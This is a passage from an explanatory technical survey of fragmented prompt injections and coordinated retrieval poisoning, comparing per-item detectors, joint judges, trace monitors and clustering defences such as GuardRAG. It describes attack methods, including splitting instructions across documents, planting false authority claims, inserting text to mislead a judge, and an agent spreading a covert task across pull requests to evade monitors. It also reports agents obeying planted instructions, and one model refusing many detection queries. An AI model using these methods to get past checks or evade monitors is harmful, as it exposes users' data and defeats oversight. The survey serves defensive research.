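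The label example is an extreme case. Real fragments usually contain some signal, such as the address outside the company in the calendar note. In the refusal experiment by Fu and colleagues, more than half of the divided requests had at least one fragment with some sign of danger. Per-item detectors also need to catch only one necessary fragment to stop an attack, and most of the attacks in the agent experiment by Lee and colleagues failed when one fragment was missing.

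A detector that checks each item separately is limited by how much the attacker's items differ from ordinary ones. Its recall can exceed its false-positive rate by at most the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. This distance is the largest gap, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an attacker's item falls in the set and the probability that an ordinary item does. An attacker who makes each fragment read more like ordinary office prose lowers this limit for every per-item detector.

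### Adding up weak signals

If each item is slightly suspicious, a defender might hope to add the suspicions together. The standard tool for this is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under an attack than without one. The ratios of independent pieces of evidence multiply, and their product converts the odds of an attack before seeing the evidence into the odds afterwards:

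odds after = odds before × r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ.

Five items with a likelihood ratio of 2 each have a combined ratio of 2⁵ = 32. If only about one set of items in 10,000 contains an attack, this raises the odds of an attack from 1:10,000 to only 32:10,000, a probability of about 0.3%. An operator who investigated every such set would go through more than 300 harmless ones for each attack.

| Likelihood ratio of each item | Five items combined, if independent | Probability of an attack |
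|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 24% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 91% |

The prior odds are only an illustration, since nobody seems to know how common fragmented injections are. Five signals together would settle whether an attack is present if each is fairly strong, but would hardly change the odds if each is weak.

Even the 32 is probably too high, because harmless documents are rarely independent. A retrieval system picks documents that answer the same question, and they may come from the same handbook or follow the same template. Suppose the suspicious feature is a sentence about sending files to some address, and it appears in 40% of attack items and 20% of harmless ones, a ratio of 2. If the harmless documents share a template, then in the extreme case either all five have the sentence or none do, so all five have it in 20% of harmless sets. If the documents were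 independent, that would happen in 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, of harmless sets.

The combined ratio now also depends on whether the attack items vary independently. If they also share a template, the ratio is 0.4/0.2 = 2, so the last four documents add no evidence beyond the first. If they vary independently, it is 0.4⁵/0.2, or about 0.05, and finding the sentence in all five documents is evidence against an attack. A defender who multiplied the separate ratios would get 32 in both cases.

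Dependence can also help the defender. In the label example, each item has a ratio of 1, but a matching pair has a ratio of 2ᵐ, about 1,000 for ten-bit labels. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, a match raises the probability of an attack to only about 9%, even before accounting for how many combinations must be checked. To use evidence like this, a defender has to know how often harmless items match, which per-item scores don't record.

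### Measured errors on complete instructions

The tests of detectors and filters described below each put a complete instruction or message into a single item, which should be easier to catch than a fragment. The results therefore probably overstate how well the same detectors would do against a fragmented injection, though nobody has measured by how much.

Chen, Li and colleagues took 900 questions with their documents from each of two question-answering collections, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and inserted instructions for phishing, advertising or propaganda into the documents. They trained a small classifier, DeBERTa, on SQuAD documents. It caught at least 99.5% of the injections in other SQuAD documents with no false positives. On TriviaQA it caught 92% to 100%, depending on the wording and position of the instruction, but also flagged 12.4% of the clean documents. Across all the detectors they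 trained, the false-positive rate never exceeded 0.22% on the collection used in training but ranged from 0.44% to 27.33% on the other.

A released detector from the company Protect AI did much worse. It caught fewer than 1% of plainly worded instructions, but 23% to 61% of those that followed a phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. It seems to have learned to recognize the phrase more than the attack. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), citing earlier work on a detector called PIGuard, describes a related problem in which a classifier trained only on injection text can come to associate attack vocabulary with malicious intent, and then flags harmless text that uses the same words. A fragment that describes an office procedure need not contain such words.

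Removal worked fairly well on the same benchmark. Segmentation removed between 94.7% and 98.9% of the injected instructions when a trained version of Qwen2-1.5B judged each sentence. With DeBERTa as the judge, the range was 80% to 100%, although DeBERTa was the better detector on whole documents. The extraction method did well when the instruction was at the end of the document, but removed as few as 42% of instructions in the middle. When Chen, Li and colleagues combined detection with segmentation, attacks on three chat models succeeded at most 16.9% of the time, compared with up to 96.4% without a defence. Nearly all the remaining successes came from attacks that inserted a fake answer before the instruction, or from plain instructions at the end of a document.

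DataFilter did even better on average. Wang and colleagues report that it cut attack success from over 40% to about 2% across three benchmarks and lowered utility by about 1%. A per-item defence can therefore be worth having against ordinary injections.

Biswas's results are less encouraging, because the test material differed more from the detectors' training data. The attacks were instructions appended to emails and tables. Some carried harmful content, such as a scam. Others had harmless content but still overrode the user's task, for instance by making the model reply in another language.

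| Detector | Missed, harmful content | Missed, harmless content | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 65% | 69% | 40% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 86 million parameters | 22% | 69% | 15% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, 22 million parameters | 90% | 97% | 3% |

On a real benchmark, ProtectAI-v2 did worse than chance, flagging 31% of the documents with a harmless-sounding instruction and 40% of those with no instruction. When Biswas ran the attacks on two small Qwen models, the attacks that the two larger detectors had missed worked about as often as the ones they had caught, roughly 40% of the time.

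To find out why, Biswas compared instructions presented alone with the same instructions placed inside a document. Benign-worded instructions received an average score of 0.070 from ProtectAI-v2 inside a document but scored 0.523 alone, so the surrounding document hid them. Length wasn't the cause, because the instruction scored 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text around it but 0.600 with the same amount of meaningless padding. The larger and smaller Prompt-Guard-2 models gave benign-worded instructions low scores in both settings, with averages of 0.005 and 0.003 inside a document, apparently because these models respond mainly to harmful content.

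The average scores of 0.070 and 0.005 are above the thresholds Biswas set for those two detectors, so a low average doesn't mean that every instruction got through. The miss rates are a better guide. The thresholds also largely guarantee that missed attacks have scores close to zero, since an attack counted as missed only if it scored below 0.028 or an even lower figure. The near-zero scores that Biswas stresses are therefore weak evidence that the detectors were confident as well as wrong.

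Some of the errors came from the threshold rather than the score. Biswas also asked a general chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether each text contained an injection. It missed 81% of the instructions with harmless content. But it scored a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless document 91% of the time, so a lower threshold would have caught many more, although no threshold would help in the label example.

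Sometimes the fact missing from the item is about the user. For *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) wrote 4,200 pairs of work emails that differed in one clause. In a pair about a supplier agreement, one email stated that company policy had pre-authorised the reader's email assistant to send acknowledgements, and the other said that an automated reply would be fine. Neither used the vocabulary of known attacks. Given only the email, two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and 0.59 at picking out the messages that claimed authority, where 0.5 is chance.

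The test is difficult for classifiers that look for attack phrases, but no amount of training would enable a classifier to determine whether the company had such a policy. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue informally that any fixed rule therefore faces a dilemma. An attacker can always claim something that would make the action appropriate if it were true, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones. Reading several items together would help only if one of them showed whether the claim was true.

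### False alarms, and warnings that change nothing

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent benchmark for detecting injections on web pages. It has 38,675 pairs of pages, and the pages in each pair differ only in that one contains an injection. Because of this pairing, a detector can't score well just by learning which topics attacked pages tend to cover. Most of the injections came from real websites between September 2025 and September 2026.

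The table gives results for HTML pages. Half of the test pages contain an injection, so recall can be estimated from the published accuracy and false-positive rate. The last column shows the probability of at least one false alarm when an agent reads 20 harmless pages, assuming independent errors.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | At least one false alarm in 20 pages |
|---|---|---|---|
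| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 24% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4.0% | 56% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | Almost 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 25% |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained BrowseSafe-Guard, a model with only 0.8 billion parameters, on the paired pages. The others are general models given a detection prompt. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to answer for at least a quarter of the pages. Its false-positive rate on HTML was 6.5% ignoring the refusals and 23.6% counting them as flags.

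Errors on related pages probably coincide, which would make the figures in the last column too high. Still, a false-positive rate that seems tolerable for one page can stop an agent on most long tasks. Lowering the threshold to pick up the faint signal in a fragment would cause more false positives. BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate rose to 7.4% when the same pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

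How Chen, Zhang and colleagues collected the injections also limits what the benchmark can show about fragments. They included a page from a real website only if a classifier or a set of text patterns flagged it and at least four of six votes by frontier models then found an injection on it. A page carrying one innocent-looking fragment would most likely have failed that test. High recall on BrowseSafe++ therefore means that a detector finds injections that models can recognise from a single page.

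A model that can recognise an injection may still follow it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave 15 of the models the attacked pages twice, once to classify and once while working on a user's task. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged that page in the separate detection test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.7% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on 2.0%. The models could detect most of the attacks they followed, but while working on the task they either didn't use that ability or didn't act on what they detected. A system can close part of this gap by running the detector separately and blocking what it flags, but this brings the false alarms described above.

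### Mosaic Prompts and who combines the pieces

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, made a related argument about filters on what a model tells its users. In Mosaic Prompts, the attack they introduced, a malicious user combines permitted pieces e₁, …, eₙ from separate conversations into a forbidden text w:

w = S(e₁, …, eₙ),

where S is the structure that says how the pieces fit. The filter examines one piece at a time and can see neither the other pieces nor S. It can therefore ensure that each answer is permissible, but not that the combination is.

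In their extreme case, the filter allows only two answers. A user can still extract a forbidden text if the model can follow instructions well enough to encode it as a string of bits. The user lets one answer stand for 0 and the other for 1, asks for one bit per conversation, and rebuilds the text. To prevent this, the filter would have to allow only one answer, which would make the model useless.

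Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is often difficult for the user, who must know S and which questions will produce the pieces. For example, a user who collects single letters learns nothing, because they must already know the text to put the letters in the right order.

With fragmented injections too, approving every part doesn't amount to approving the whole. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues draw the same conclusion about defences that inspect or sanitise inputs independently, and suggest that detection may require linking information across sources and keeping relevant context over successive interactions. Glukhov and colleagues made a similar point earlier, in 2023, when they noted that a tool such as an email interface might combine permissible outputs into an impermissible action.

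Their pessimism applies less well to fragmented injections. A Mosaic user combines the pieces in private, out of reach of the provider's filter. In a fragmented injection, the agent combines them, so the fragments, the user's request and the resulting action all pass through a system the defender runs, and the defender can in principle examine them together. The attacker also has a harder job than the Mosaic user, because the agent has to work out S from the fragments or the task. If the attacker spells out S to make this easier, the defender has more to find.

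A filter that has all the pieces can still reach the wrong verdict. Glukhov and colleagues did not analyse "global" checks, which consider several inputs and outputs at once, but they expected such checks to still face the problem that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permissible. The defender's advantage also depends on what the system stores. If the fragments arrive in different sessions and the system doesn't record where a saved value came from, the filter again checks one piece at a time, much as in the Mosaic case.

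## Checking several items together

A joint check bases its verdict on two or more items at once, so it can use the relationship between fragments, which a detector that reads one item at a time has no access to. A defender can give a judge everything the agent has read, compare selected pairs of items, ask a model what the items call for when read together, or keep a record across turns. Very few studies seem to have tested these designs on injections split across items. Most of the evidence comes from related problems, in which the user is the attacker or each injection is contained in a single item.

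### One judge for the whole set

The simplest design puts a second language model, the judge, between retrieval and the agent. The program marks each item's boundaries and source, and gives the judge the items along with the user's request and a list of the agent's tools. The judge then checks whether the items together would lead the agent to do anything the request doesn't cover. The judge has no tools, so text that misleads it can cause a wrong verdict but can't make it take actions such as sending an email. It should also list the items that led to its verdict, because removing one of them may stop the attack, as it usually did in the agent experiment by Lee and colleagues.

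A separate judge makes sense even if it is the same model as the agent, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that models often follow injections they can detect. The judge is also explicitly told to look for combined harm, and a similar instruction made models much safer in Fu and colleagues' refusal experiment.

Joining the items into one text and running an ordinary injection detector on it is a poor substitute. The wiki page and the calendar note still don't form an instruction when joined, so a detector trained on complete instructions has nothing to find. The extra text may also hide any signal, as the surrounding document did for one of the detectors Biswas tested.

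### Comparing pairs, and what it costs

A judge may do better with two short texts than with twenty. But n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 items, and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, which is 1,140. If the check wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pairs, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per retrieval is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁹⁰ ≈ 17%.

| What the check compares | Comparisons for 20 items | Times it reads each item | At least one false alarm |
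|---|---|---|---|
| The whole set | 1 | 1 | 0.1% |
| Every pair | 190 | 19 | 17% |
| Every triple | 1,140 | 171 | 68% |

The table assumes the same 0.1% error rate for every kind of comparison, which favors the whole-set judge. Errors on pairs that share an item will probably coincide, which would lower the 17%. The figure can't exceed 190 × 0.1% = 19%, regardless of how the errors depend on each other.

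An agent that retrieves 20 new items ten times during a task would have an 85% chance of at least one false alarm. To reduce the chance of a false alarm to 1% per retrieval, the check could wrongly flag only about one in 19,000 harmless pairs. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence would require testing about 57,000 harmless pairs without an error.

Checking every pair still doesn't cover attacks split into three fragments. In a three-item version of the label example, the attacker draws two labels at random and chooses the third so that all three add up to zero, ignoring any carry beyond m bits. Any two of these labels are as random as two harmless ones, so checking pairs does no better than chance. Checking all three together catches every attack.

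A defender can save work by comparing only some of the pairs. Suppose outsiders could have written 4 of the 20 items. Only 70 pairs contain at least one of those four, and the chance of a false alarm falls to about 7%. But every such rule leaves some pairs unchecked, and an attacker who knows the rule can target them.

| Which pairs to compare | In the supplier example | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
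| Items on similar topics | Finds the pair, since both texts concern summaries | Fragments on subjects that look unrelated |
| Items that share a name or an unusual term | May find the pair through the word "final" | Fragments whose link neither text names, as with the vegan cake |
| An item naming data with an item naming a destination | Finds the pair | Deletions, false answers and other aims without a destination |
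| Pairs with an item that an outsider could have written | Finds the pair if outsiders can edit the wiki or the calendar | Dishonest insiders and hijacked accounts |
| Items that score highest on their own | May pick the calendar note and leave out the wiki page | Fragments that read like ordinary office prose |

### Stating what the items jointly call for

Another design splits the judge's work in two. One model reads the request and the items, then lists the steps someone following all of them would take, naming the data, the recipient and the items behind each step. A second model, or ordinary code, compares that list with what the user asked for. It never reads the items, so planted text can reach it only through the list.

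*AgentWatcher* (2026) comes close to this. Its judge compares the agent's response with the user's task, treats any additional task as a sign of injection, and lists every injected instruction in the outside text. The judge is allowed to list only instructions that appear in that text, which suits injections that are written out whole. In the supplier example, neither text contains an instruction to send the annex outside the company. A judge for split injections would have to state the objective it inferred and cite both sources.

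For the supplier request, the reconstruction would be to write the summary, attach the price annex and email both to the archive address. The employee asked only for a summary, so the annex and the email are additions. If the calendar note were genuine and the address belonged to a records firm that keeps the company's archive, only the address in the reconstruction would differ.

| What the comparison can draw on | Attacker's address | Company's real archive |
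|---|---|---|
| The items alone | Accepts | Accepts |
| The items and the user's request | Flags | Flags |
| The items, the request and a list of approved addresses | Flags | Accepts |

The verdict depends on who controls the address, and neither the request nor the planted texts can establish that. The list of approved addresses also has to be stored where the attacker can't change it. If the judge accepted a retrieved page as proof, the attacker could plant a third text approving the address, much like the emails with invented authority that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote.

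With such a list, checking the outgoing email's recipient would stop this attack without any reconstruction. Reconstruction is more useful when the recipient is permitted but should not receive the data, or when the system needs to know which fact to look up. It may also help a person approving the action, because "send the price annex to this address" is easier to assess than twenty documents.

In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested a related two-step monitor, extract-and-evaluate, in which one model quotes passages from the record of an agent's work and another scores the quotes. It did about as well as the best of their other monitors. But the extractor may miss a fragment of an injection that looks ordinary on its own, such as a sentence about annexes.

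### Keeping a record between turns

An agent rarely receives all its items at once. If a judge rereads the whole set each time one of 20 items arrives, it reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 items. To reduce this, the system can store a line after each item, such as "final summaries include the price annex (wiki)", and the judge can compare the next item with those lines instead of rereading the earlier items. The lines have to include details that look unimportant when they are written.

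Storing suspicion scores takes less space. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes prompt-shield, software that keeps a moving average of detector scores for each source. In one test, after ten scans from a source scored below the threshold, it blocked a later scan from that source at a lower confidence. This works against an attacker who keeps probing with inputs that score just below the threshold. However, if every fragment scores 0.02, the average stays at 0.02 no matter how many fragments there are. The wiki and the calendar would probably also count as separate sources, each with its own average.

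Giving a monitor more history may not be enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a covert task over several pull requests (proposed changes to code). Monitors that were only given more history failed, and only one that tracked how suspicion built up caught the agent. In this experiment, the agent itself was the attacker, and its work presumably left something suspicious to track.

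A record also needs a rule for which events belong together. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied users who split a forbidden task into permissible requests, send them from accounts that the service can't link, and combine the answers elsewhere. They built 91 such tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They allowed each defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. All ten defences either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded these limits. On types of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

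The defender against a fragmented injection has an advantage because the fragments come together in the defender's own agent, usually during one task for one user. The defender loses this advantage if the record covers only a single session and the fragments arrive months apart. Keeping everything for longer would let the defender connect them, but it would also create many more harmless combinations to check.

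### Fragments in security logs

A direct test of checking items together would split injections across separate items, include harmless sets of related items for comparison, and report recall and the false-positive rate. No published study seems to have done all three. Lee and colleagues found that attacks worked when the fragments were in separate tool outputs, but they tested no detectors and left stronger defences to future work. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues examined nine benchmarks and describe only one of them, StepJack, as studying multi-payload attacks.

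The closest match is a study of security logs. Companies use language models to summarise these logs and sort alerts, but outsiders can write text into them because a server records parts of whatever it is sent. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of them adversarial, and tests three commercial models on it. The attacks were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the output. Their success rate averaged 83.4% and reached up to 88.2%.

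The researchers then split the injected text across several entries to get past filters that keep no memory of earlier entries. This succeeded 76.4% of the time on average. If the two averages cover the same models and aims, splitting the text lowered the success rate by only seven percentage points.

Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, a hardened prompt and output validation, which reduced successful attacks by 90.4% and left 8.4% of attacks succeeding. These figures fit a starting rate of 88.2%, the highest in the baseline tests, better than one of 76.4%, so they probably describe ordinary injections rather than split ones. They also do not separate the effect of any joint check from that of the other layers.

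The setting otherwise closely resembles a fragmented injection, in that an outsider plants the pieces and an honest analyst asks the question. But log entries are easy to check together because they reach the model as a batch of similar records. The damage is also mostly a misleading report, although an analyst may act on it.

### Harmless steps in a harmful plan

A check can also examine an agent's plan. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, in *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, studied office requests that a planning model turns into three subtasks for other agents. In one example, an employee asks for board members to get live customer account data on their personal devices. The plan extracts the records, reformats them and publishes them to an outside service. Each step is routine, but together they publish personal information without the approval that company policy requires.

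The researchers tested 14 such requests, and the two classifiers that screened the subtasks approved all 42. They then gave each whole plan to the Compositional Intent Verifier, a judge built on a small Mistral model. The judge must cite the policy clause that a plan violates. It classified ten plans as unsafe and four as uncertain. It raised no false alarms on eight permitted plans, but with so few plans, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 31%.

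Ahad and colleagues report that the judge, together with a set of fixed rules, detected all ten confirmed attacks. This result is partly circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed attack only if the judge classified it as unsafe. The rules provide better evidence because they played no part in that definition. They trace data through the plan and check for patterns such as bulk retrieval followed by a transfer to an outside destination. They flagged nine of the ten confirmed attacks and none of the eight permitted plans. Ahad and colleagues also propose rejecting plans automatically when the judge's probability of a violation exceeds 0.85, but only four of the ten attacks reached that level.

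The study also gives some reason to think the harm was visible in individual steps, not only in the whole plan. When another language model examined the steps one by one, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 plans, so better checks on individual steps might have caught many of these attacks.

In semantic intent fragmentation, one person makes one request and the system divides the work, with no planted text involved. The judge receives the complete plan before any step is carried out. An agent that chooses each step after reading the previous tool output has no such plan for a judge to check, and injected fragments may change what it does next.

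### Monitors for decomposed requests

Pramod and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of single-message and whole-conversation checks. Their benchmark has about 6,200 traces, which are transcripts of a user, an agent and its tools. In one part, a malicious user divides a harmful task into three to thirteen requests. A second copy of each harmful trace has harmless requests mixed in, so that a monitor can't rely on the harmful ones being adjacent. In the other part, an injection arrives in a tool output.

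The table gives results for monitors built on Gemma 4 26B. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful trace above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall is the largest share of harmful traces that a monitor flagged while flagging no more than 10% of harmless ones.

| What the monitor reads and judges | Decomposed requests, AUC | Recall | Injections, AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
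| The current message, for a harmful action | 0.90 | 78% | 0.92 | 82% |
| Everything so far, for the combined intent | 0.96 | 96% | 0.52 | None within the limit |
| Everything so far, for a harmful current action | 0.95 | 94% | 0.985 | 99.7% |
| Quotes from everything so far | 0.95 | 93% | 0.99 | 99.5% |

Reading the message history raised the monitor's recall on decomposed requests by 15 to 18 percentage points. This is the best available evidence that linking messages helps, though the monitor that read one message at a time already caught most of the attacks.

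The score of 0.52 looks worse than it is because the harmless traces in the injection part also contain injections, which the agent refuses. A monitor that flags the planted text whether the agent obeys or refuses correctly detects an attack each time, but the benchmark counts about a third of those flags as errors. The result shows that judging content can't reveal whether the agent obeyed, not that such a monitor would fail to find injections.

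The monitors often raised flags at the wrong time. The researchers counted how often a monitor's first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal. On decomposed requests, the monitor that judged combined intent flagged within this window in only 17% of harmful traces, and the best monitor did so in about half. Nearly all the other flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early warning is better than a late one, but a system that stops at every preparatory step will interrupt a lot of legitimate work.

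Neither part of the benchmark contains a fragmented injection. The decomposed requests come from a malicious user, and each injection is complete in a single tool output, so the high recall on injections doesn't measure recall on fragmented ones. A false-positive rate of 10% would also be too high for most office agents.

### Where joint checks break

Long texts are a problem for judges as well as agents. In the refusal experiment by Fu and colleagues, GPT-oss-120b was less safe when the fragments were far apart, and a judge built on the same model might share this weakness. Pramod and colleagues also cite a finding that monitors often do better with less information. Dividing a long text into sections would make each judgement easier, but the wiki page and the calendar note might then end up in different sections.

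A judge also can't assess what the agent hasn't retrieved. A judge that has seen only the wiki page can reasonably find nothing suspicious, so the system has to check again when the calendar note arrives. If the agent acts in between, the second check may come too late. In Rehberger's attack on Devin, the agent followed the first page's instructions and started the file server before it visited the second page. At a minimum, a system should repeat the check just before any action it can't undo.

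Genuine instructions are often spread over several documents. A company may keep its rules on reports in one place and its mailing addresses in another, and an employee expects the agent to combine them. A judge that treats every combined instruction as an attack would make the agent much less useful. Tests need harmless cases with the same structure as the attacks, or they will underestimate the judge's false-positive rate.

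Finally, an attacker can plant text meant to mislead the judge. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) added such text to malicious log entries and had GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, label them. Plain orders to disregard earlier instructions never worked, but false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of the malicious entries benign. This fell to 15% when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data, but was 33% when the researchers also restricted the answer to fixed labels. Summaries were easier to manipulate, with text imitating the end of the log and a final verdict succeeding in 96% of cases without defences and 38% with the output restricted.

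Each of those injections was complete within one entry. With a joint judge, one such injection can change the verdict on all the other items. The attacker could plant the two supplier texts and add a third meant only to get the judge to classify the others as safe. The third text would have to state this explicitly, so a per-item detector could catch it, and defenders therefore have reason to run both kinds of check.

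## Finding coordinated groups of retrieved documents

Coordinated poisoning needs a different kind of joint check, because its documents support a false answer and need not contain any instructions. If an employee asks when a supplier's contract expires, and four of the five pages the assistant retrieves give the wrong month, the assistant will probably repeat it. A judge looking for actions the employee never requested would miss the attack, because the assistant only answered the question.

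Unlike the fragments of a divided instruction, coordinated documents largely repeat each other, so removing one of five may change little. But a defender can look for this repetition. If some of the retrieved documents resemble each other more than documents on the same question normally do, the system can remove the whole group before the model answers.

### One false answer in five documents

*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* tests an attack in which each document only slightly supports the false answer. One document stresses details that make the false answer plausible, and another links the question to ideas associated with that answer. A third blurs the difference between the true and false answers, a fourth presents the false answer as background knowledge, and a fifth states it briefly. By default, the misleading material takes up about a fifth of each 120-word paragraph.

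The researchers ran the attack in all 108 combinations of two question collections, three retrieval methods, three retrieval depths, three database arrangements and two answering models. They then used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack success rate on average.

| Change to the system | Average effect on attack success, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Retrieve five documents instead of two | +7.6 |
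| Use graph-based retrieval instead of keyword matching | −6.4 |
| Add a second, clean copy of the database | −8.4 |
| Poison the second copy as well | +11.0 |
| Answer with gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +8.8 |

A second copy of the database helps only if the attacker can't write to it. With both copies poisoned, attack success is 2.6 points higher (11.0 − 8.4) than with a single poisoned database. The number of documents retrieved matters because the attack relies on several weak documents being retrieved together. Retrieval by meaning generally offered some protection, but the regression adds 14.2 points to attack success when it is used with five documents on MS MARCO, a collection of web search questions.

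Retrieving more documents doesn't necessarily help the attacker if the database holds enough correct ones. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) added large numbers of texts with correct answers to five question collections. The success rate of PoisonedRAG, a standard attack that plants passages supporting a chosen wrong answer, fell from 81% to 5% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, and from 62% to 3% on Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. On the enlarged collections, retrieving more texts didn't raise attack success, even though it brought in more planted ones. However, a variant of another attack, CorruptRAG, still succeeded on 12% to 44% of questions.

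*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* also proposes a measure of how openly a document pushes the false answer, the Document Poisoning Alignment Rate. Each sentence receives up to 100 points, mostly for stating the false answer together with terms from the question. Instruction-like wording, false authority and repeated keywords add smaller amounts. A sentence with at least 70 points counts as poisoned. The document's score is

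Δ = 0.45 × (percentage of poisoned sentences) + 0.35 × (average sentence score) + 0.20 × (highest sentence score),

and a document below 30 counts as normal. By this measure, most of the attack's text looked normal, while a more direct attack left a much stronger signature.

A document with a normal score can still contain the false claim. Suppose a document has six sentences, the last of which states the false answer and scores 80, while the others score 0. Then Δ = 7.5 + 4.7 + 16 = 28.2, so the document counts as normal. Scoring also requires the false answer, which a defender doesn't know in advance. The measure is useful for comparing attacks, but it gives little idea of how often a real per-item detector would miss them.

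### Clustering the retrieved documents

*GuardRAG* (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that looks for coordinated groups of retrieved documents. It runs after retrieval and before the model answers, and makes no extra calls to a language model.

GuardRAG first retrieves ten documents instead of five, to bring in more evidence from clean documents. If two are almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, it keeps only the higher-ranked one.

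GuardRAG then groups the remaining documents. It measures the distance from each document's embedding vector to its nearest neighbour, sorts these distances, and sets a threshold in the middle of the largest gap between consecutive ones. In one example, the question is what award the father of the footballer Kasper Schmeichel won in 1992. Five planted documents give the answer as World's Best Defender instead of World's Best Goalkeeper. Their nearest-neighbour distances run from 0.32 to 0.36, and those of the other five documents start at 0.61, so the threshold is 0.49.

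A standard algorithm repeatedly merges the closest documents or groups until the average distance between every two groups exceeds the threshold. In the example, the five planted documents form one cluster and the others remain separate. If the threshold would exceed 0.70, GuardRAG sets it to zero, which in effect turns grouping off. The 0.70 limit comes from the typical distance between harmless documents retrieved for the same question.

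Finally, GuardRAG scores every cluster of at least three documents:

S = r × ln(n + 1) × 1/σ,

where r is the cosine similarity between the question and the cluster's centre, n is the number of documents, and σ is their average distance from the centre. (A tiny constant added to σ prevents division by zero.) For five planted documents with r = 0.8 and σ = 0.2, the score is 0.8 × ln 6 × 5, or about 7.2. A looser cluster of four harmless documents with the same relevance and σ = 0.4 scores 0.8 × ln 5 × 2.5, or about 3.2.

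GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score, which here is the planted one. It has no minimum score, so it would remove the four harmless documents if they were the only cluster of three or more.

The approach depends on planted documents being unusually alike. Jiao and colleagues checked this on 900 cases, using 100 questions from each of three collections under each of three attacks. In 896 cases, the planted documents were closer to each other, on average, than to the harmless ones. In 862, all the planted documents fell into a single cluster. They did so least often on MS MARCO under an attack that used the retriever's internal details, where they shared a cluster for 82% of questions.

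With GuardRAG and five planted documents per question, attack success averaged between 0.8% and 16.2% over six answering models, depending on the attack and the collection. GuardRAG wrongly removed at most 10% of the harmless documents. Grouping accounted for most of the drop in attack success. In a test on HotpotQA with three planted documents and Llama-2-13B as the answering model, retrieving ten documents instead of five without any filtering lowered attack success only from 76% to 74%. Filtering five documents lowered it to 8%, but the model answered only 60% of questions correctly. Filtering ten lowered attack success to 3% and raised accuracy to 86%, probably because more harmless documents were left.

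### When honest documents agree

Harmless documents can also form tight clusters, because of the same dependence that makes the weak-signal calculation unreliable for per-item scores. Jiao and colleagues tested this without any attack. GuardRAG removed 11.4% of ordinary retrieved documents, and the model answered 90% of questions correctly. When the researchers added paraphrases of correct passages, GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the documents and accuracy fell to 72%. Adding near-identical copies didn't cause this loss, because the earlier step had already reduced them to one.

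Removing clusters conflicts with relying on extra correct texts as a defence. Those texts made attacks fail for Zhang and colleagues, but they might form a compact, relevant cluster that GuardRAG would remove. The filter might therefore take away much of the protection a company gets from having many pages that confirm the same fact.

GuardRAG can also remove true and false documents together. In a second example, the question is which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in. Five planted documents give Montgomery County, and four genuine ones give the correct answer, Lehigh County. All nine are about the same town, and the largest gap separates them from a tenth text, a page of apartment listings. The threshold is 0.697, just under the cap. GuardRAG puts the nine in one cluster and removes them all, leaving only the listings.

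The model still answered Lehigh County, presumably from memory. The three question collections in these tests are old and mostly cover public facts, so the accuracy figures may understate the harm of removing legitimate evidence. A model couldn't answer questions about a company's own prices or contract dates from memory.

### Isolating documents and counting votes

A system can also prevent documents from reinforcing each other in the model's context. RobustRAG, a defence from 2024, has the model answer separately from each document or small group of documents, then combines the answers, for example by a vote. This limits the influence of a single planted document. *Cordon-MAS* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports that RobustRAG reduced attack success from 27.5% to 14.3% in tests with one planted document per question.

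Coordinated poisoning can corrupt the vote among retrieved documents. RobustRAG assumes that fewer than half of these documents are malicious. Jiao and colleagues compared it with GuardRAG using ten retrieved documents, of which the attacker had planted three or five. The table shows their results averaged over three collections.

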